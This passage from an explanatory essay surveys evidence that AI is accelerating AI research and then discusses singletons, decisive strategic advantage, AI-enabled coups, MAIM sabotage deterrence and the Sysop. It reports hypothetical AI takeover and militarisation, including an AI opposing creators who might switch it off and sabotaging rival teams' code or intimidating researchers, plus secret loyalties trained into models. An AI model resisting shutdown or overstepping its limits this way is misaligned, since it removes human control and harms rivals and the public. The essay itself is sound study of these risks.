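Anthropic says that the eightfold increase in code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. One reason is that a program can be longer without being better, and an AI lacks the reason to keep it short that a person typing every line has. Anthropic also reports that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by May 2026, so some of the growth probably came from lower-quality code.

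Faster coding also changes what work people choose to do. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one kind of error, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would never have assigned anyone to the job for that long, so the fixes did not save it four years of labour. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a May survey of AI use among technical workers. People who use AI for tasks that it does quickly, but that were hardly worth doing before, report large gains in speed and much smaller gains in value.

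Coding is also only part of research. A simple way to allow for this is the Cobb–Douglas formula from economics, which raises each input to a power that reflects its importance and multiplies the results. If coding and everything else are equally important, each has a power of ½, and eight times the code with no other change gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research. If the power for coding is ¼, the same increase in code gives about 1.7 times the research.

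Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, made a more careful calculation of this kind (Kwa, 2026). He assumed that each new line was as good and as concise as the old ones, which is doubtful, and found that every standard model he tried gave a gain per researcher above two. He presented the result as his own opinion and noted that some colleagues disagreed.

Asking researchers how much faster they work avoids counting lines of code but relies on their judgement. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspected the true figure was lower. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had found that a similar staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

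Controlled trials are better evidence, but they have become difficult to run. In METR's trial in early 2025, software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. METR (2026) tried to update the result a year later and concluded that developers were probably faster with AI by then, but could not say by how much. It had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it had no reliable way to time people who ran several agents at once.

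### Cotra's inference from twice the pace to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. She argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have far more than doubled the researchers' speed, because their labour is only one of several things that progress depends on.

1. **The doubling is real, and AI caused most of it.** She takes this from METR.
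2. **Software has to make up for compute.** A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to supply the whole acceleration, so its own progress must more than double. Cotra puts the figure at 2.5 to 3 times, then widens it to 2 to 3 to allow for doubts about the size and cause of the speed-up.
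3. **Researchers need experiments.** She assumes that labour and the compute for experiments matter equally and combine in the Cobb–Douglas way, and that only labour has accelerated. The speed-up in labour then has to be the square of the speed-up in software, or about 4 to 9 times.
4. **Ideas get harder to find.** Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Hiring more people used to compensate for this at the old pace, but hiring has not accelerated, so AI has to contribute more every month just to maintain the new one. After several months of this, she estimates, the speed-up in labour is about 10 times.

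In the second step, the required software speed-up depends on how much software used to contribute to progress. If software and compute each contributed half, software's contribution must triple, from one half to three halves of the old total, to double overall progress while compute's contribution stays the same. If software contributed two-thirds, its contribution must rise to 2.5 times its old level.

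Cotra compares the speed-up to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. A tenfold increase in staff would achieve much less. She adds that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from their internal models. This figure agrees strikingly well with the calculation but adds little to it, because people are poor at estimating their own gains from AI.

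A separate estimate gives some support to the middle steps. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026), Greenblatt calculated that researchers working four times as fast would make progress 1.75 times as fast. He gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45, which is slightly more weight on labour than Cotra gives. With those weights, speeding up software 2.5-fold takes about 5.3 times the labour, which is within Cotra's range of 4 to 9. But at the time he thought that AI was speeding up Anthropic's researchers by only about 1.55 times, and he wrote that a real fourfold gain would make him expect full automation of research much sooner.

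The third step is the weakest because small changes in the weight it gives to labour have large effects. A 2.5-fold speed-up in software would require about 4 times the labour if that weight were two-thirds, and almost 16 times if it were one-third. The fourth step adds an allowance that Cotra herself calls very uncertain. Her conclusion that researchers are sped up by much more than a factor of two follows from almost any version of the model, provided METR is right about the cause, but the figure of ten is a rough guess.

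She then argues that the process could compound, since better models would speed up the researchers further. She writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This assumes that each improvement in the models will keep raising the researchers' output by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the work, which a single year of measurements cannot establish.

### Two other explanations

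In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist responds to METR's estimate by suggesting that Anthropic may simply have been later than OpenAI to speed up. In 2024 OpenAI began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason step by step. Its scores on the public capabilities index started to rise about twice as fast, and nobody attributed this to AI doing the research, since the agents of the time were not good enough. Anthropic's scores did not speed up in 2024, but did so by about the same amount in late 2025. Each company thus sped up once, and the two effects did not compound into a fourfold speed-up for the industry's leading edge.

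METR concedes that other factors mattered in late 2025, which fits this account, but it thinks that AI explains most of the acceleration now. The evidence for that is redacted. Scores should climb steadily after a one-time change in method, whereas they might climb more and more steeply if AI is driving the research. But if Cotra is right that AI has to contribute more each month just to sustain a given pace, a steady climb is compatible with both explanations.

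If nostalgebraist is right, the episode is also evidence about how long a lead lasts. OpenAI's new method put it ahead of everyone else, and Anthropic caught up about a year later with a similar gain, as one would expect if rivals can copy or rediscover each other's advances.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli accepts that AI has sped up the researchers but thinks METR gives it too much credit. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. Counting that growth brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

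This would also lower Cotra's number. With Greenblatt's weights, software could progress 2.5 times as fast if labour and experimental compute both rose to 2.5 times their old trends, without anyone working five or ten times as fast as before. An AI improving its own software does not automatically get more chips. Someone has to buy them, even if AI caused the acceleration by making them worth buying. Tadepalli concludes that limits on research compute would be an effective way for governments to regulate the pace.

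### Benchmarks and ordinary work

The writer Ramez Naam doubts that benchmarks reflect what AI can do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on test scores with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. The measure is the length of task, in the time a person would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on 1 September, index scores gave a figure of 26.7 hours. OpenAI's data gave about 12 minutes, which is 133 times smaller, and Google's gave about nine minutes. When Naam uses the same models on both sides of the comparison, the gap narrows to 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. He also finds that the real-world figure at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

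Naam attributes this to test designers choosing tasks a machine can score, which leaves out most of the mess of real work. In an experiment on unpublished conference papers that Salvaggio described, agents handled the engineering but chose hypotheses badly, which is consistent with Naam's explanation.

These figures are hard to reconcile with superintelligence in a year, but they are consistent with a doubled pace of research. A researcher can gain a great deal from an agent that often fails, as long as the failures are easy to spot and the agent can try again. The 80% standard is also demanding. The OpenAI agents met it only on tasks of about 12 minutes, yet they completed almost half of the tasks that take two to four hours. Naam's data do undermine the inference from test scores to full automation, because a system that designs its successor without people has to catch its own failures.

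Anthropic has not published comparable data, so Naam could not test it in the same way. One possible reply to him is that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. He calls it irresponsible for a company to announce that AI may soon double its pace while withholding the best evidence. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is reasonable for technical details but less convincing for totals such as the number of experiments run each month.

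### Does each gain pay for the next?

AI can double a company's pace of research without creating a self-sustaining loop. Tom Davidson of Forethought treats these as separate conclusions in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He now expects the full automation of AI research much sooner than he did before, but he is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed supply of compute, and thinks it "could go either way".

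He divides the feedback loop into three stages. In the first, better models add to the labour available for research. The evidence has changed his mind most about this stage, because a moderate rise in index scores brought a large increase in labour. In the second, that labour produces research, although the supply of experiments is limited. He reasons that the most severe version of the compute bottleneck must be wrong, because progress doubled when labour accelerated and compute did not. A bottleneck might still appear later, and some improvements might work only in ever larger training runs. In the third, research produces better models. He has become slightly more optimistic about this stage because methods such as reinforcement learning produced more progress than expected from the added effort.

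The argument about the second stage relies on the point that Tadepalli disputes. If Anthropic's researchers had much more compute for their experiments, the past year is weak evidence of what would happen without that increase.

Cunningham and colleagues thought a self-sustaining loop would have needed a roughly tenfold gain in research productivity over the 16 index points they examined, and Cotra's figure is close to that. But Anthropic's models have improved since then, and the required gain rises as they improve. Over 20 points, it would be sixteenfold.

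To settle the matter, researchers would need several figures for each new generation of models:

- **The gain in labour**, from trials in which researchers do the same kind of work with and without the newest model, and in which somebody judges the value of the results as well as the time they took.
- **The compute used for experiments**, kept apart from the compute used for training the main models and for running the agents.
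- **The improvement in software**, measured on unfamiliar and open-ended research as well as on standard tests.

With these, an analyst could subtract the effect of new chips and new staff and check whether the remaining progress was still accelerating. If its pace doubled once and then held steady, that would point to a single large gain. If its pace kept rising from one generation to the next, each gain would be helping to produce the next, at least for now.

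Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how they divide their compute. The compute figures would partly answer Tadepalli. A rise in AI's share of the research would be harder to interpret, because that share could reach 100% while progress slowed, if new ideas became hard enough to find.

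## Bostrom's singleton and how one AI could become dominant

An intelligence explosion could leave the world with one superhuman AI or with several rival ones. It could also improve everyone's technology and leave the balance of power roughly unchanged. The outcome depends on the leader's head start, how quickly its discoveries reach everyone else, and whether its rivals allow it to continue.

### One decision-maker at the top

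*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. The term comes from set theory, where a singleton is a set with one member. The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy. It must also control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

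The definition covers much more than dictatorships. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine, and a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world. A singleton might not have a headquarters. For example, a moral code might require its followers to favour one another over outsiders. Once enough people follow it and can check who else does, outsiders gain by joining, and eventually everyone does. Bostrom would count the followers as a single agency if the code coordinated their behaviour closely enough. An AI singleton could also be nearly invisible, enforcing a few background conditions such as security while people ran their own affairs. Other writers have developed this idea into designs for a machine guardian.

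Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it could solve coordination problems that independent powers may not be able to. Every state might prefer a world without some new weapon but build it anyway, because it can't trust the others to hold back. Such arms races are expensive even when they don't end in war, and a singleton could stop them. It could also prevent a wasteful race to colonise space, or stop one group from using a decisive technology against everybody else. The last example is slightly odd, since that group might become a singleton itself, but Bostrom answers that a singleton created beforehand could share the benefits more fairly.

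Bostrom's main argument against a singleton is that a bad one would ruin a whole civilisation. When a single state goes bad today, competitors may overtake it, its citizens may emigrate, foreign ideas and technology may spread into it, and other countries may invade. Its reformers can also see what is possible by looking at more successful societies. Under a bad singleton there would be no other societies to make any of this possible, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

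Under Bostrom's definition, a singleton must be able to prevent wars but doesn't have to do so. A world ruler who let subject peoples fight each other, as long as none threatened the ruler's position, would still be a singleton.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. He points to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international organisations. The trend has been mixed recently, since the United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now, largely because empires broke up. He also describes a route that doesn't depend on this trend, in which an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use its technology to stop everyone else from catching up.

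### A decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom developed this route to dominance in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The holder may or may not use this advantage, and a singleton forms if it does.

Bostrom's historical comparison is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, when the United States may have had a decisive strategic advantage or been able to get one. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened to bomb any country that started a nuclear programme, or used the monopoly to bargain for a strong world authority. The United States never made the threat, but in 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected.

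Bostrom thought an AI would be less likely than a government to pass up a chance at dominance. Governments hold back partly because they are unsure of winning and because their own officials might disagree or disobey. Most people also won't gamble everything they have for a chance at unlimited gains. An AI with unlimited aims, no internal factions and a better estimate of its chances would have fewer reasons to wait. This depends heavily on its aims, though, because an AI that simply did what its owners wanted would leave the decision to them.

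Bostrom judges whether anybody will get such an advantage by comparing the gap between the leading projects with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts days and the projects are months apart, the leader finishes before the next one starts. If it lasts decades, many projects go through it at the same time. A takeoff of months or years could have either result, and most of the estimates researchers now discuss fall in that range.

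### What a six-month lead is worth

In Ord's example, a leader six months ahead of its rival speeds up tenfold. Before the rival speeds up too, the leader makes progress that would now take five years, though the rival is still only six months behind in calendar time. The same calculation works for other leads and speed-ups.

| Lead by the calendar | Worth at twice today's pace | At ten times | At thirty times |
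|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 4 months | 8 months | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | 15 years |

Five years is a long time in AI. In December 2021, ChatGPT was still almost a year from release, and a company with only the models of that time could not compete today.

The table assumes a single jump in speed. If progress instead follows the standard model of self-improvement, the lead depends on the returns to research effort. If two projects follow the same curve six months apart, and the first doubling of software quality takes 12 months, the leader's software is initially about 1.4 times as good as its rival's. By the time the leader has improved a thousandfold, this ratio has risen to 3.2 if the returns are 1.5, stayed at 1.4 if they are 1, and fallen to 1.1 if they are 0.67. Returns below 1 therefore let rivals close the gap even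 if they never work faster than the leader did at the same stage.

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger describe a disagreement about whether the leading AI project would pull further ahead. Bostrom expects its lead over the second project to grow because further improvement will become easier. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that intelligence may grow only logarithmically, in which case the lead would shrink and several AIs of similar power would appear.

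### What shrinks the lead

The size of a project's lead can depend more on how quickly rivals copy its work than on how early it started. If a rival can steal or reproduce everything the leader knew a month ago, the lead is one month. If progress were ten times faster than today, that month would still equal ten months of progress at today's pace, so the rival would have to copy quickly as well as thoroughly. A rival that stole the work would also need enough chips to run it.

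Rival projects may start their self-improving AIs close together. Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that if 1,000 teams were to succeed at random times within one year, the second would follow the first by about eight hours. They concede that most AI teams are not trying to build general intelligence. With five serious contenders, the same assumption gives an average gap of two months. Real teams read each other's work and hire each other's staff, so their timing isn't random and the gap is probably shorter. A team that learns that a rival has started may also launch its own self-improving AI before it is ready, which would narrow the gap but reduce safety.

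A lead in AI software also takes time to become a lead in weapons. If the leader's AI research runs at ten times the normal pace for six months, it gains five years of AI progress but has only six months to build factories and test what they make. Chan and colleagues note that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation all take time. The main exception is cyberwarfare, where the weapons are software. Chan and colleagues think a state might turn a modest lead there into a decisive one, although defenders could also work at the speed of AI.

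Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether, with better missile defences, drones and cyberweapons. But the state would have to stop nearly every warhead. If an enemy launched 1,000 and the defence stopped 99% of them, ten would still get through. The state would also need to be confident that its defence would work this well without ever having tested it in a war. A lead that would overwhelm a country without nuclear weapons could therefore fall well short of decisive against one that had them.

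### Yudkowsky and Hanson on whether one project can pull away

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued for several weeks over whether one AI project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI's sudden growth in power.

As Hanson summarised it, Yudkowsky's guess was that a single AI could go from weak and unnoticed to strong enough to take over the world within a few weeks, largely by improving itself. Yudkowsky replied that a week is short only by human standards. An ordinary processor of the time could carry out about a million billion sequential operations in a week.

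Yudkowsky thought that the gains from self-improvement would stay with the AI that made them. Two AIs seeing an apple for the first time would each form their own concept of it, as if in different languages, and AIs with different designs would find it even harder to exchange what they had learned. An AI could change its own code far more easily than it could sell the change to a mind that ran on different code. Biological humans couldn't use such improvements at all. He expected an AI with no concern for people to take over the world rather than trade with it, if it had to choose, because it would get far more of whatever it wanted that way.

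Hanson responded with an imaginary company called UberTool. It makes tools that help make better tools, keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge with costs so low that it can dominate most industries. Few investors would believe the plan, and Hanson asked why anyone should believe the same story about an AI. The closest real case he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In the 1960s Engelbart saw that computers could help people improve computers, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later he had lost most of his funding and the team had broken up. Hanson concluded that most tools need a few brilliant insights and also thousands of small ones from a large community of makers and users.

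Hanson also compared earlier turning points in history. The first form of life seems to have left no trace of any competitor, but the spread of farming and industry was far less one-sided. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking much more easily between groups by then. He therefore expected the next great acceleration to be worldwide, with the economy taking between a week and a month to double.

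By the end, the two had narrowed their disagreement to what makes an AI better. Hanson distinguished an AI's architecture, its basic design, from its content, the mass of smaller things it knows. If progress came from architecture, a few insights might put one project far ahead. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective, though Hanson thought even this would be nowhere near enough to take over the world. If progress came mostly from accumulating content, and developers shared standards, the whole industry could grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead of the others.

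They disagreed about the politics too. Hanson expected property rights and law to protect people, because the AIs would need the same institutions to keep the peace among themselves. Yudkowsky thought the AIs could easily agree to exclude humans from those protections. He found a future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent", because many independent powers would waste vast resources defending themselves and nobody could stop the worst of them from abusing the minds they owned.

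### How the debate looks in 2026

Yudkowsky and Hanson both misjudged the technology. Yudkowsky dismissed neural networks, and Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical design could produce human-level intelligence. Neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text have since come closer to human-level intelligence than anything else. Yudkowsky was right that one general system would do many different jobs, while Hanson seemed to expect many specialized systems. But Hanson correctly predicted that an AI would need to inherit much of what humans already knew.

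The evidence so far favours Hanson on whether one project can gain a large lead over the others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have models of roughly comparable strength. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by four months. OpenAI released its first model trained to reason step by step in September 2024, and Anthropic released its own about five months later. The barrier that Yudkowsky expected between different designs hasn't stopped the companies from keeping up with one another, partly because human researchers carry ideas between them.

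Early in the debate, Hanson listed factors that make competitors more or less equal. Several of them apply directly to the AI industry.

| Factor | Effect on the lead | The AI industry in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks and copying | Shrinks it | Open models are only months behind |
| Shared standards | Shrinks it | The leading companies use broadly similar neural networks |
| Dependence on others | Shrinks it | Every developer needs advanced chips from a fragile supply chain |
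| Shares in each other | Makes losing easier to accept | Google has invested in its rival Anthropic |
| Past wins helping to win again | Widens it | Better models do more of the research and earn money for more chips |

All this evidence comes from years when people did most of the research, whereas Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens when machines do it. Companies may also leak less of their research to competitors. The leading companies keep their strongest models to themselves for a time, and Anthropic has withheld research evidence from publication to avoid helping competitors. If AI agents make most of the discoveries on a company's own computers, fewer employees will take those discoveries to their next job.

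The field could also become more unequal even if ideas kept spreading as quickly as they do now. If research went ten times as fast and open models stayed four months behind, the gap would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace.

### A small group in command of the AI

The dominant actor could also be a person or a small group whose AI obeys them. Tom Davidson of Forethought, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025).

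Anyone who seizes a country needs many other people to cooperate. In August 1991, for example, the coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need the people who might refuse.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace human staff with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model that the army or the government later adopts. Or a few people could keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it to plan a takeover, design weapons and break into computer systems. They propose that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that independent experts check models for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions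 have access to the most powerful capabilities. Chan and colleagues add that people with secret access to such a system could use it to win over key decision-makers one at a time.

Solving the technical problem of alignment would make this danger worse in one respect, because an obedient AI is more useful to someone plotting a coup than an unreliable one. Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the 2008 debate, made a similar argument about "ems", human minds running on computers. Hanson expected ems to arrive before other advanced AI, and in his scenario ordinary people stay rich because the ems obey the law and respect people's property. Shulman answered that if people could control ems that well, a state could use the same control to create a global singleton. He also doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in the hands of a private company.

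A group that seized a country with no lead in AI would gain control of only that country. But if the country already had a decisive advantage, a coup would also remove the officials and officers who might have objected to using that advantage abroad. Bostrom thought human governments might let such an advantage lapse, partly because their officials might disagree with one another.

### Why the prospect of dominance could start a war

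Fear that a rival will become dominant could cause a war before any state achieves dominance. A state that expects to be helpless in two years has a reason to fight now, while it still can. The state leading in AI could promise not to use its advantage, but it has no way to bind itself to that promise once the advantage is complete. This is a commitment problem, familiar from theories of war between states. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. They think that a country with a weak AI programme might even choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

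These fears don't have to be accurate. In the 2008 debate, Hanson described a "total tech war", in which each side believes that whoever gets a technology first will destroy the other. Such a war exists as soon as any substantial group believes in it, so he urged people not to discuss AI in those terms. He added that governments have long overestimated the advantage of being first and wasted money on races they were told they had to win.

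Yudkowsky replied that the effect of believing in a race depends on the technology. If progress is smooth enough, no participant dominates even if they all keep secrets. If it is steep, one of them will pull ahead, but only if they stop sharing. If it has cliffs, one participant may be able to take over after a single further discovery, however much everyone shared beforehand. Believing in a race can therefore help cause one only in the steep case, and Yudkowsky expected AI to have cliffs. The AI industry in 2026 looks more like the steep case, with close competitors who have learned a great deal from each other and are growing more secretive. If so, Hanson's warning applies, and governments that treat AI as a race for survival could help create such a race.

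Even an AI built to impose peace would cause alarm. Hanson pointed out that if people expected a plan to take over the world to succeed, most would regard its announcement as an act of war, no matter how benevolent the makers said their AI would be.

The military theorist Ben Zweibelson (2023) argues in *The Singleton Paradox* that an AI singleton could free civilisation from war, or could set off a catastrophic war between those who have one and those still trying to build one. Under Bostrom's definition, an AI that still had to fight serious rivals would not yet be a singleton. The paradox is therefore about the transition, when the prospect of permanent peace gives each side a reason to attack.

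Zweibelson blames humanity's failure to form a singleton mainly on a lack of intelligence, since no ruler or government has been able to make good enough decisions for everyone. This explanation leaves out the people who fought would-be world rulers because they wanted to stay independent. A more intelligent ruler might defeat them more easily, but its intelligence would not give them a reason to consent. He is more persuasive when he warns that a superintelligent system might develop ideas about war that its human commanders could not understand, leaving them in charge in name only. Writing in 2023, he found no serious debate about any of this in the armed forces.

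Turchin and Denkenberger go further and argue that an AI would tend to become a military power even if its makers meant well. An AI with global goals would seek power over other actors because they could get in the way of almost any of those goals. To protect everyone on Earth from less benevolent AIs, for instance, a benevolent AI would have to be able to stop them anywhere. Its opponents would be its own creators, who might switch it off; states; other teams close to building an AI; and any AIs that already existed. It might deal with the other teams by erasing their hard drives, inserting errors into their code or telephoning researchers late at night to intimidate them.

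Turchin and Denkenberger define militarisation broadly, to include any means of killing opponents or changing their will without negotiation. They compare the process to the history of communism, which began with the aim of improving workers' lives and later helped put the world at risk of nuclear war. The comparison shows that good intentions don't prevent an arms race, but it doesn't establish that every AI would start one. An AI with limited goals, or one that left security to human governments, would have much less reason to arm itself. Turchin and Denkenberger reply that an AI with no wish to dominate would probably have little influence on world events. This seems too strong, because an AI could have great influence as an adviser or mediator.

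A small difference in power between an AI and states could make it harder for the AI to dominate the world, but could also make an attempt more destructive. An overwhelmingly strong AI might disarm everyone with little bloodshed, although the states it disarmed would still regard this as an act of war. If states had advanced AI and cyberweapons of their own, Turchin and Denkenberger expect a more violent struggle.

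### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using this fear to keep any one state from dominating. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

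The AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a summary from Hendrycks's own centre, explains why rivals have a reason to stop a state from building a superintelligence, even without knowing whether the state would keep control of it. If the state keeps control, it can threaten its rivals, and if it loses control, the AI may threaten everyone.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage is feasible because advanced AI needs enormous data centres, which give off so much heat that builders can't easily put them underground. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They recommend that states plan a series of increasingly serious attacks and discuss with each other what would trigger each one. The clearest trigger would be a large number of AIs designing the next generation without human researchers.

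The nuclear comparison is loose because MAIM relies on the threat of sabotaging a project before it finishes, as with the efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, rather than on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that MAIM lacks reliable retaliation and that a victim might not know who had attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can work without retaliation and can deter even if nobody can identify the saboteur.

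The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues make a more damaging objection. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is successfully sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. If a government valued success at 20 times what it would lose in a successful attack, it would still gain on average by continuing unless the sabotage had more than about a 95% chance of working. Deterrence would need near-certain sabotage, some further punishment, or a government that seriously feared losing control of its own AI.

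Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could help even if a state continued its project. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting the project, which would slow it down. It might also choose less alarming research methods, and if it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would know its intentions. These are real benefits, but most come from delay and better information. Further punishment would require escalation, which carries its own risk of war.

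Rehman and his colleagues also worry that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early, and Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, worries about sudden advances that rivals can't observe. Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. That is largely true, but a doctrine that makes sabotage legitimate could still make mistaken attacks more common. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that rules would be safer than improvisation, provided the states actually agreed on them.

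The proposed trigger has another weakness. David Abecassis argues that once AI research is fully autonomous, superintelligence might follow within days or weeks, too soon for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. Even with that much time, rivals would have to notice that research had become autonomous, and the change may be gradual. Chan and colleagues report company figures showing that the share of Anthropic's research and development carried out by AI with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If that share keeps rising, there may be no particular day on which a foreign government could say that the company's research had become autonomous, and most of the evidence would be inside the company.

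Chan and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated AI research, and that they practise in war games. MAIM also requires governments to leave their own projects somewhat exposed, since Hendrycks and Khoja advise against defences so strong that rivals would see them as a drastic escalation. A government that took this advice would have to protect its AI models from theft while leaving the computers that run them open to attack.

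## The Sysop and the AI Nanny, proposals for a machine guardian

Hendrycks and his co-authors want to keep any one AI from becoming dominant, but two earlier proposals describe a dominant AI that would keep the peace. The Sysop is a superintelligence that would underlie the physical world and block violations of people's rights, but otherwise leave them alone. The AI Nanny is a less powerful machine that would watch over the whole planet for a limited time and then hand over control. Either would be a singleton, since no other power could overrule it.

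### The Sysop

Yudkowsky described the Sysop in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a design study for an AI that would care about people. The name is short for "system operator", the person who runs a shared computer. The Sysop would control what each person could do with the matter of the solar system, much as an operating system controls what each program may do with a computer's memory. Yudkowsky called it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". People could ask it for anything, including their own upgrade to superintelligence, and it would refuse only requests that broke a set of citizenship rules. For example, it would not kill someone on request, or upgrade a person against their will.

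Yudkowsky hoped that people would hardly notice the Sysop. In his example, a man who hates interference can do whatever he likes with the matter he controls until he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at someone else's house. He then gets an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, but he argued that an all-powerful machine need not be meddlesome. It would still need a great deal of information about what everyone was doing, because it would prevent crimes instead of punishing them afterwards.

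The case for the Sysop began with Greg Egan's science-fiction novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live peacefully as software in separate communities called polises. Yudkowsky objected that Egan never explains why they are at peace. He argued that freedom, wealth and immortality might satisfy nearly everyone, but a single aggressor would be enough to start a war.

If each new superintelligence founded its own polis, most of these AIs would be benevolent, but eventually one would be an aggressor and swallow everyone not already protected by another superintelligence. Yudkowsky compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each new AI had a 1% chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor would be 63% after a hundred AIs and 95% after three hundred.

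Perfect defences would create a different problem, because the rulers of a sealed polis could create and torture trillions of victims and nobody outside could stop them. Yudkowsky thought a single underlying system would probably solve both problems. Communities might still set their own rules on top of it, as long as those rules did not permit abuse.

The card argument assumes that the established superintelligences do nothing about newcomers. A group of benevolent superintelligences could inspect each new AI and contain any dangerous ones, which would solve the problem without putting one Sysop in charge. But if they worked together closely enough to do this reliably, Bostrom would count the group as a singleton too.

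Yudkowsky also sketched how the Sysop might take charge. A friendly superintelligence develops nanotechnology, turns itself into the Sysop and spreads tiny machines across the Earth. It offers each of the six billion people alive at the time a choice between staying on Earth and becoming software with a six-billionth share of the solar system. Anyone who wants to create a new person might have to give that person enough computing power to live on, so that people can't make themselves poor by making copies of themselves. Nobody can refuse the Sysop itself, since it keeps a presence on Earth to protect those who stay.

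He thought an AI could safely hold this much power because he believed that humans had evolved a tendency to abuse power, which a designed mind need not share. He also left the final decision to the AI. It would become a Sysop only if it predicted that this would turn out well, and it would leave civilisations independent if it concluded, for instance, that no single entity deserved so much trust. This is a weak safeguard, because the AI would be judging its own fitness for the role.

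### Why Yudkowsky moved to other proposals

Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an AI that would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish we were. The AI would act where those wishes agreed, rather than follow a fixed list of rights, and could replace itself with something else if people would want that.

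Yudkowsky's main worry was that mistakes would become permanent. Before a Sysop could enforce individual rights, somebody would have to define both a right and an individual. He wrote that if he dared to set down ten rights, he would get at least three of them wrong. He also asked what an AI that served each individual's wishes separately would do with a six-month-old baby. The baby's mind contains no wish to become a human adult, so an AI that took its wishes literally might turn it into something its parents would not recognise. If the programmers had built in absolute respect for the individual, nobody could overrule the result. A collective process could later decide to become an individualist one, but not the reverse.

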